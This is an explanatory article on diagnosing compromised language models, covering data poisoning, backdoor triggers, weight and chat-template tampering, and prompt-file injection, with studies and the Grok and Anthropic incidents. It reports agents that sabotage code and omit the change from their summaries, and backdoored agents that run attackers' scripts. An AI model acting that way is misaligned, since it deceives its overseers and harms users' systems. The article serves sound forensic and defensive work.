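# Diagnosing a compromised AI model: poisoned training data, altered weights or another entry point

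## What can be compromised in a deployed model, and what does "partly poisoned" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the model predicts its training text well. Nobody writes this behaviour by hand or can reliably infer it from the weights. When a deployed model starts to misbehave, for instance by inserting insecure code into a customer's project, its operator therefore has to work back from the behaviour to where the fault got in, because there is no bad line in the program to look for.

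That place is the entry point. It may be the text the model learned from, a later round of training, the stored weights, or the instructions and documents the model receives while it runs. Diagnosing a compromised model means telling these apart. Investigators use methods from machine-learning research on hidden behaviours and from ordinary computer forensics, such as checking logs and file fingerprints. The diagnosis matters financially because the remedy can range from editing one file to retraining the model from the start.

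### From collected text to a running service

Developers start building a language model by collecting text, most of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page or edit an online encyclopedia can add text that a future model may be trained on. Placing harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the word fragments a model reads). That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

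In the next step, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The finished model is called a base model, and others can make more specialised models from it. An outsider can influence pretraining only through the text, while an insider could also change the training code or its settings.

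Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it is the stage at which most companies first get involved in training. They download an open-weight base model, meaning one whose weights are public, or upload examples to a provider that runs the training. Fine-tuning may update every weight, or it may leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of weights added to it. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicality of that route less than web poisoning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers at this stage by what they can access. Some can only add examples to the training data. Others can edit weights directly, publish a doctored adapter for others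 to download, or upload data to a fine-tuning service without seeing the model's internals. Most of the literature assumes an attacker who controls only training examples, so there is probably more published evidence on poisoned data than on the other routes.

Preference training usually follows. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. The comparisons are training data too, and an attacker among the raters could corrupt them.

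Then someone packages the weights into files with a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a chat template, a script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The packager may also merge an adapter into the weights or store the numbers at lower precision to save memory. At this stage, an attacker can hide malware in a model file or its metadata, so that loading the model runs hostile code on the machine. An attacker can also ship weights that contain a hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware scanning as the first defence against hostile code. Hidden behaviour in the weights is a subtler problem, and Microsoft had to develop a separate scanner for it.

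The last stage is serving. The operator writes a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), connects tools, and may set up retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the model's input. All of these can change what the model does without changing its weights.

### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

A backdoor is a learned or inserted behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, sets it off. Early research used odd strings of characters as triggers. Li and colleagues list much broader ones from recent work, including long text templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern. An operator reading a user's complaint may therefore see the trigger without recognising it.

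Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all triggered inputs tested

Two other figures measure how narrow the behaviour is. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain something similar to the trigger. A model with a well-hidden backdoor scores high on all three.

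The success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model misbehaves on a prompt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one bad result in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 7% and 32 attempts, that is about 90%. An investigator who tries a suspicious prompt once and gets a normal answer has therefore learned very little.

Some compromised models have no trigger. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" to mean a broad shift in behaviour after further training, in which the model refuses too little or too much across many kinds of input. They add that a single attack can both plant a backdoor and cause drift.

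### What "partly poisoned" means

A "partly poisoned model" (not an established technical term) is one that was trained on some bad data in an otherwise sound process. The code and settings were as intended, and the stored weights are exactly those that training produced.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 60,000 support conversations, and a dishonest contractor wrote 40 of them to plant a backdoor. If the 40 were in the dataset when the team approved it, and the job then ran as recorded, the model is partly poisoned. Every fingerprint the company took will match, because the poison was already there when it took them. If instead someone swapped the dataset after approval, or altered the script so that it added the 40 conversations, this is tampered fine-tuning, meaning that the job's data, code or settings differ from those on record. The two models might behave identically, so the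 company could tell them apart only by comparing the job with its records.

Weight tampering occurs when someone changes the weights directly or replaces the weight file after training. No training example caused the behaviour, so even a thorough search of the dataset will not find the cause. The evidence is the difference between the deployed weights and a reference checkpoint, a trusted copy of the weights that training produced.

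The labels also depend on who is investigating. If a developer unknowingly trained a base model on bad web pages, the developer would call the model partly poisoned. A company that later fine-tuned it on clean data, with a clean process, would call it a faulty base model, and the company's own records would contain no trace of the cause.

"Partly poisoned" describes the training data and should not be applied to the model. Good and bad examples adjust the same weights, so poisoning one-thousandth of the data does not mean that only one-thousandth of the model is compromised.

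### Why the poisoned share is a poor guide to the damage

Earlier researchers measured the poisoned text an attacker would need in pretraining data as a percentage of the dataset. By that measure large models look fairly safe, because even a small percentage of an enormous dataset is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute directly tested the assumption that the amount needed grows with the dataset.

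Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

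The planted behaviour was crude: the model was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share about 22 times smaller. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but Souly and colleagues suggest that this may be offset because larger models also learn more from each example.

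Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same training batches. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the team had inserted the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why.

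It is unclear how far this carries over to a commercial model. The pretraining experiments implanted backdoors that made models produce gibberish or, in a smaller set of runs, switch from English to German. They used models of up to 13 billion parameters and did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic's own summary of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing flawed code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

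A year later some of that gap closed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each into an agent that issues commands on a computer, using only clean data for every later stage. The planted behaviour was a dangerous one: on meeting the trigger, the agent should issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. It survived. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command:

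| Model size | Trigger: a kind of file path found in normal use | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All six figures come from models that read the same amount of text with the same poisoned share, so neither the share nor the number of bad documents would have predicted the differences in damage. Those differences came from the size of the model and the type of trigger. The results are not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, roughly 240 times what the gibberish backdoor took. However, Hu and colleagues also recorded some successes with their largest model at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount used in the earlier study.

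Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Poisoning a model through fine-tuning can take far less data. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, had needed only ten poisoned examples, less than $100 and about an hour to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a serious security hole. A press account of one demonstration is weak evidence for any exact threshold, but the number of examples is consistent with published research. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), reviewing earlier fine-tuning attacks,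 found that tens of examples, often under 1% of the data, tended to decide whether an attack succeeded.

The damage can also spread well beyond the subject of the data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. An investigator who searched that training set for text about telegraphs would have found none.

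### One symptom, several entry points

If a coding assistant starts putting unwanted or insecure code into its users' projects, poisoned fine-tuning data could be the cause. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes how tampered code in public repositories can enter a company's own model during fine-tuning and have no visible effect until a particular prompt triggers it. The poison could equally date from pretraining, as in the work of Hu and colleagues, in which case the company's fine-tuning data is not the source. Or the company may have downloaded a compromised copy of the model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints because either can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

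A model may also misbehave when its weights are sound. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a simulated project. A malicious software library used by the project wrote a new instruction file into the project folder. Codex treats such files as trusted guidance, and after reading this one it inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk a compromised library already poses. That may be a fair judgement of severity, but the case is still hard to diagnose, because a user would have seen an assistant sabotage code and hide the change, as a backdoored model might.

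The timing of a backdoor's appearance can also be misleading. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate reached 92.0% right after the first round of clean fine-tuning. An operator who compared the model before and after that round would have wrongly blamed the fine-tuning data.

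The operator needs to identify the actual entry point because a repair aimed at the wrong one leaves the cause in place. Retraining doesn't remove a hostile instruction file, and restoring the weights from a backup also restores a backdoor learned from poisoned training data. The entry point also determines who else is exposed. A bad system prompt affects one product, whereas a faulty base model affects every model built on it.

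### Faults with no attacker behind them

Many of the same symptoms arise by accident, and investigators who assume malice from the start will misread them. Microsoft notes that improper modification through "benign failures" can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. A team might load an adapter made for a different version of the base model or use the wrong chat template, or a dataset might contain examples mislabelled by mistake.

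Harmless training data can also make a model less safe. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that benign fine-tuning examples could weaken the safety behaviour of models that had learned to refuse dangerous requests. The bird-name experiment is similar, since no single training example in it was malicious. A model that writes insecure code may also have learned to do so from ordinary public code written without malicious intent. Help Net Security notes that the three unsafe patterns in the study it covered, which include switching off certificate checks in web requests, often appear in such code.

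A deliberate change to a model's weights may be what the model's users wanted. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their makers removed the tendency to refuse requests. All of these models have different weights from their originals, so a difference in weights alone can't show whether someone also added a backdoor.

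Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* counters that poisoning has already happened in the wild, and cites PoisonGPT, a model that inserted falsehoods and looked just like the genuine one on a public site. But PoisonGPT was a demonstration, so it shows that such an attack is possible and gives little evidence of how often it happens. Semgrep also holds that reliable detection tools do not yet exist, so some cases may have gone undetected. When a model misbehaves and the operator has no other evidence, an ordinary fault is still the more likely explanation, though nobody has measured how much more likely.

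### Entry points and the records they should leave

A model's behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which cause is responsible, so much of the diagnosis depends on records made beforehand. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog reply to Semgrep, argues that the central problem is integrity, and calls for a documented lineage, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of tampering on the files themselves. The easiest such evidence to produce is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. A signature also proves who vouched for the file. The table lists the records an operator would hope to find for each entry point, though only the base model's developer is likely to hold those for the stages before the model changed hands.

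| Entry point | Who controls it | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Authors of public pages; the developer who selects the text | List of sources with collection dates; hashes of the stored files |
| Pretraining run | Base-model developer | Code version, settings, order of the data, training log, hashed checkpoints |
| Base model as received | Developer and hosting site; the operator who chooses the copy | Publisher's signature, exact version, hash at download |
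| Fine-tuning data | Operator, contractors, sometimes users | Approved snapshot with its hash; origin of each example |
| Fine-tuning job | Operator or a fine-tuning service | Code and settings as run, access log, hash of the resulting weights |
| Preference data | Raters and the firms that employ them | Each comparison with a rater identifier and date |
| Adapter | Its publisher; the operator who installs it | Publisher, hash, matching base-model version, date of any merge |
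| Stored weights | Anyone with write access to the storage | Signed hash from the end of training; hash at each loading; access log |
| Package files, including tokenizer and chat template | Publisher or packager | Hash and version history for every file; malware scan results |
| System prompt, tools and instruction files | Operator; suppliers of connected software | Version history; log of the full text the model received |
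| Retrieved documents | Document authors; whoever runs the document index | Log of which document version entered which answer |

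## Is the fault in the model or in the software and instructions around it?

The system prompt, chat template and tokenizer prepare a language model's input, and an inference engine runs the model and picks each token according to its decoding settings. A fault in any of these can make a sound model look compromised. Such faults are usually easier to repair than a fault in the weights, so it makes sense to look for them first. The basic method is a swap test, in which the investigator replaces one component at a time with a known good copy and checks whether the failure stops. This requires that the operator still have the system that failed.

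### What to save before changing anything

An operator whose model misbehaves should copy everything involved in the failure before rolling back the latest change or restarting the servers. Those steps may be right for the users, but they can wipe out the evidence. The outputs can vanish quickly too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting about South African politics in unrelated conversations. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the posts stopped within a few hours and many were deleted.

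The table pairs each thing to save with the version an investigator would later test it against.

| Component | What to save | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The files on the failing server, with their hashes | Reference checkpoint or the publisher's original |
| System prompt and tool instructions | The full text the model received | Last approved version |
| Retrieved documents | The exact passages in the model's input | No documents, or a hand-checked set |
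| Chat template | The template in the model file and any that overrides it | Template in the original publisher's repository |
| Tokenizer | Its files and version | Publisher's original |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, sampling limits, random seed | Documented defaults |
| Serving software | Versions of the engine, libraries and compiler, with their settings | Last release before the failure |
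| Hardware and routing | Server, chip type and batch size for each request | The same request on another type of machine |
| Failing requests | Inputs, outputs, times and number of attempts | Similar requests that succeeded |

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. A batch is a group of requests that a chip processes together, and some faults appear only at certain batch sizes.

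An investigator needs the text the model actually received, which may differ from the prompt on file. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident. In July 2025, the company blamed a second failure on particular sentences in the prompt. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of them appeared nowhere in the published history, so an investigator who relied on the public copy would have tested the wrong prompt. Willison concluded that xAI's manual process for updating that copy was inadequate.

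Privacy controls can also make failing requests hard to keep. Anthropic explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protected users but also kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. An operator with similar rules needs a way for users to deliberately share a failing conversation.

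### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the law also limits what a company may change during an investigation. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives the deadlines as at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

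Under paragraph 6 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

So the provider may alter the system, as long as it tells the authorities first. A swap test on a separate copy seems to fall outside the restriction, because it doesn't change the deployed system. An emergency rollback is harder to classify. It is a corrective action, which the paragraph requires, but it may also remove the cause before anyone has examined it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the Commission's draft guidance on these duties as barring changes during the investigation that could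 affect the analysis, unless the provider informs the authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 2026, lists the final guidance as unpublished. Until it appears, the cautious course is to save a complete copy and notify the authorities before rolling back.

The duty probably binds very few companies so far. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The EU amended the Act's timetable in July 2026, and the amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, but does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for those rules: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall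 under EU safety law. Article 73 therefore formally applies, but until December 2027 hardly any system seems to belong to the high-risk class it covers. This conclusion is inferred from the dates, and a court could disagree.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission published a separate reporting template in November 2025 for serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The July amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office will receive serious incident reports under its expanded powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

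### The swap test, step by step

1. Build a separate copy of the failing system from the saved files.
2. Send it the saved failing requests many times and record how often the failure occurs. If it never occurs, the copy lacks something the live system has, such as a routing rule or heavy traffic.
3. Replace every component with its known good version at once. The failure should stop. If it continues, the cause is something the two systems share, or one of the "good" copies is bad too.
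4. Go back to the failing copy and replace a single component. Run the same requests the same number of times, then put the suspect component back before replacing the next.
5. When a replacement ends the failure, try the reverse. Put the suspect component into the system from step 3, where everything else is good. If the failure appears there, that component can cause it without help from another faulty part.
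6. Divide the component and repeat. With a system prompt, for example, remove one line at a time.

A sensible first step is to replace whatever takes the least effort to change, usually the prompt, the template and the decoding settings. If there are many components, the investigator can save time by replacing half of them at once, then half of whichever group contains the fault. With eight components and a single cause, this takes three rounds, whereas replacing them one by one takes up to eight.

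If the failure stops only when the weights are replaced, the next step is to check whether anyone altered the old weights after training, starting with checksums and signatures. Swapping out retrieved documents is not enough to test their role, because the model may have learned a false statement in training that also appears in a retrieved document.

A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't replace the weights or the engine, but it can send the same requests to the same model on another provider's platform. If the failure appears on only one platform, the weights are an unlikely cause. One of the Anthropic bugs described below affected Anthropic's own service but not the outside platforms that offered the same models.

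### How many clean runs a swap needs

Engines usually pick each token at random from a weighted list, so a failure can seem to stop after a swap that had no effect. If it occurred in a proportion *p* of runs before the swap, the chance of *n* independent clean runs in a row is still:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 7%, bringing this chance below 5% takes 42 clean runs, and bringing it below 1% takes 64. If *p* is 0.8%, bringing it below 5% takes 373 clean runs.

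Testing many components calls for the stricter standard. If one of eight components is at fault, and swapping out a sound one has a 5% chance of appearing to fix the problem by luck, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the seven sound components will look faulty. Repeating the apparently successful swap with fresh runs takes little extra work and can catch such mistakes.

The formula also assumes that one run doesn't influence the next, which is not always true of a large service. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a badly configured server, its later messages tended to go there too. Twenty retries in one conversation could therefore provide little more evidence than a single trial. Investigators should spread their runs over separate sessions, servers and times of day.

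Setting the temperature to zero makes an engine choose the most probable token every time, which removes most of the randomness and makes two versions easier to compare. But it can also change the fault. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. A related bug the following summer appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. It is safer to reproduce a failure under the original settings before simplifying them.

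A swap may also reduce the failure rate without bringing it to zero. This could mean there is a second cause, or that the component only makes another fault worse. The investigator then has to compare two rates, each with a margin of error. If 15% of 500 runs fail, for example, the margin is about three percentage points either way.

### When two components fail only together

Sometimes either of two replacements ends the failure. The likely explanation is that each component is harmless without the other. To check, the investigator runs all four combinations of good and suspect versions and compares the failure rates, written here as *F*:

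interaction = *F*(both suspect) − *F*(only A suspect) − *F*(only B suspect) + *F*(neither suspect)

If the result is near zero, the two components contribute separately. If it is close to *F*(both suspect), almost all the failures need both.

Even if replacing a component stops the failure, that component may not be at fault. Suppose a phrase in the operator's system prompt triggers a backdoor in the model. Replacing either the prompt or the weights ends the failure, yet the prompt may be harmless. If the operator blames the prompt and rewrites it, the backdoor stays in place and will respond to the next person who uses the phrase. The investigator has to read the prompt and judge whether it would cause a sound model to misbehave.

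Two components may also each cause the failure independently. No single replacement will then end it, even though replacing everything in step 3 did, so the investigator has to try replacing components in pairs.

### Compromised chat templates

A chat template can be one half of such a combination. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), from the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research, tested what happens when someone alters the template but not the weights. They used 18 open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the genuine and the altered template, each with and without a trigger, and asked 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions. The trigger was an ordinary request to answer precisely.

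With the genuine template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Adding only the trigger (a request for precision) or only the altered template changed this by an average of 1.7 points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so a reader who did not know the subject would have had no reason to doubt them. Deleting the request for precision would have stopped the failure, so an investigator who tried this might have blamed the user's wording for a fault in the template.

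Accuracy dropped severely in every model family, though by different amounts. With the trigger, it was 25.3% for the Qwen models, 9.2% for Llama and 4.4% for GPT-OSS, which also had the lowest ordinary accuracy. In a separate experiment, an altered template made models insert a web link chosen by the attacker. They inserted it in 90% of triggered answers when the link was in plain view and 81% when it was hidden in the page's code, but never in the other three conditions.

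When Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three models on four widely used engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. All four engines run the template before passing the text to the model, so the model receives the same altered input from each. Swapping in a new engine that loads the template from the same model file will therefore not end the failure, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the weights are at fault.

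Agents were vulnerable too, though less uniformly. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the altered template got two models to carry out the attacker's instruction in 61% and 69% of runs with the trigger, and in at most 0.8% of runs without it. A third model, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19% of triggered runs, which the team attribute mainly to how it reasoned. In many of the failed attacks, it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room before it finished reasoning, so the low figure is not good evidence of resistance. In a demonstration with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the agent built a clean web application in five runs without the trigger. When the developer used an ordinary phrase that served as the trigger, the agent added a script from an outside address and did not mention it in its explanation.

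Scanning the weights cannot detect an altered template, because the weights are unchanged. The template is text stored beside them, often in the same file. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, which scans for malware and unsafe code, and report that none of the scans raised a warning. An altered template contains neither, since it uses ordinary template commands to give the model instructions, and the harm comes from the model following them. The team later removed the files. They also informed Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, but neither had committed to a remedy when the team wrote its paper.

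Hashing the whole file would expose an altered template only if the operator has a hash of the genuine file to compare it with. Fogel and colleagues studied templates in GGUF, a popular format that packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file. The original developers usually publish their models in another format, and volunteers convert them to GGUF, so the operator may have no official GGUF file to compare with. A hash taken after downloading an altered file would show only whether the file had changed since the download.

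Comparing the template itself is easier. An investigator can extract it and check it line by line against the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this and say that the added lines would stand out. However, many companies customise their templates for legitimate reasons, so checking at scale would produce many false alarms. This matters much less in a single investigation, since the operator should be able to explain every difference. The study shows how well such an attack could work, but the researchers made all the altered files themselves, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

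### Grok's altered prompt, May 2025

In the May incident, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to questions on subjects such as business software. According to xAI's statement, quoted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone bypassed the company's usual review of prompt changes and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

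xAI did not explain how it found the cause. The exact time suggests that it had a record of the edit and matched it to the start of the strange replies. The symptoms fitted a prompt change as well: the same subject came up in conversations that had nothing in common, which is what one would expect from an instruction added to all of them. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had restored the previous prompt, and noted that the company had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for another incident that February.

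Platformer reported that the behaviour ended within hours, but that xAI explained it only late on 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. How long xAI took to find the edit is not public. The company did not name the person responsible or publish the altered text, so outsiders cannot check its account. Grok posted that a rogue employee had changed its prompts, but this is not independent evidence, because a model has no access to the record of who edited its prompt and may be repeating what it has read about the incident.

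### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. On 9 July Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a weakness in the model. But xAI's fuller explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update to code that fed into the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back obsolete instructions.

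xAI noticed the replies the next morning and began investigating. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. To find out which instructions mattered, the team ran what they called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, much like step 6 of the swap test. They identified three passages, which told Grok to be unafraid of giving offence, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human in an engaging way.

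Tone-matching instructions would do little harm in a friendly conversation, but xAI said they led Grok to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hateful ones. By that account, much of the failure came from the combination of the instructions and users' posts. This may not explain everything, since Engadget reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published its explanation late on 11 July, about four days after the update. The explanation is more detailed than the one in May, but xAI did not publish the results of its ablations.

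### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

The Anthropic case took much longer to resolve. In early August 2025 users began complaining that the company's Claude models had got worse. The complaints looked at first like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate bugs in the systems that served the models:

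| Bug | Introduced | Removed | Revealing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Fix began 4 September; complete by 18 September | Some users had repeated trouble while others had none |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; outside platforms unaffected |
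| Compiler bug in the step that selects likely tokens | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | A small test program gave correct results on ordinary processors |

The routing bug caused the most confusion. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it worse, and it peaked at 16% two days later. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the routine change. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

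A workaround for another problem had been hiding the compiler bug. Part of Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities at one numerical precision and part at another, so the two could produce different most likely tokens, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. Removing it exposed a fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The engineers eventually replaced this method with an exact one. An investigator who restored the old sampling code would have seen the failure stop, even though that code still contained the underlying fault.

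Anthropic's routine tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause. Fixing the TPU setting on 2 September could not end the complaints because the other two bugs were still active. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows that by 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, the company believed it had found all the causes. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working setup from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

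The company could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4. It rolled back the change for that model anyway, because the rollback had little downside and the bug might have affected users.

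## Did the model learn the bad answer or read it in a document?

A language model can repeat a falsehood that was never in its training data, because its input can include web search results, company documents and stored notes from earlier conversations. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces the suggestion to a Reddit joke in the model's input.

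An attacker can do the same thing on purpose. The planted text has to rank high enough for the search to fetch it, and then push the model towards the wrong answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted five passages per question in databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. Their nine attacks succeeded on 69% to 100% of the targeted questions without changing the model's weights.

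Deleting such a passage may be a complete repair, but only if the model did not also learn the falsehood in training.

### The sources-off test

The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to ask the failing question under four conditions, many times each:

1. with the original input, exactly as saved;
2. with every outside source switched off, including web search, the document index, stored memory and tool results;
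3. with the original input minus the suspect passage;
4. with the suspect passage put back.

This is the swap test from the previous section applied to a single passage, and it needs as many runs. In the table, "wrong" means the model often gives the bad answer under investigation.

| Original input | Sources off | Passage removed | Passage restored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | The model read the answer in the passage |
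| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Another source supports the same answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model gives the answer unaided, whether or not the passage also supports it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model gives the answer unaided, the other documents correct it, and the passage undoes the correction |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | The original failure was rare, or something else changed between runs |

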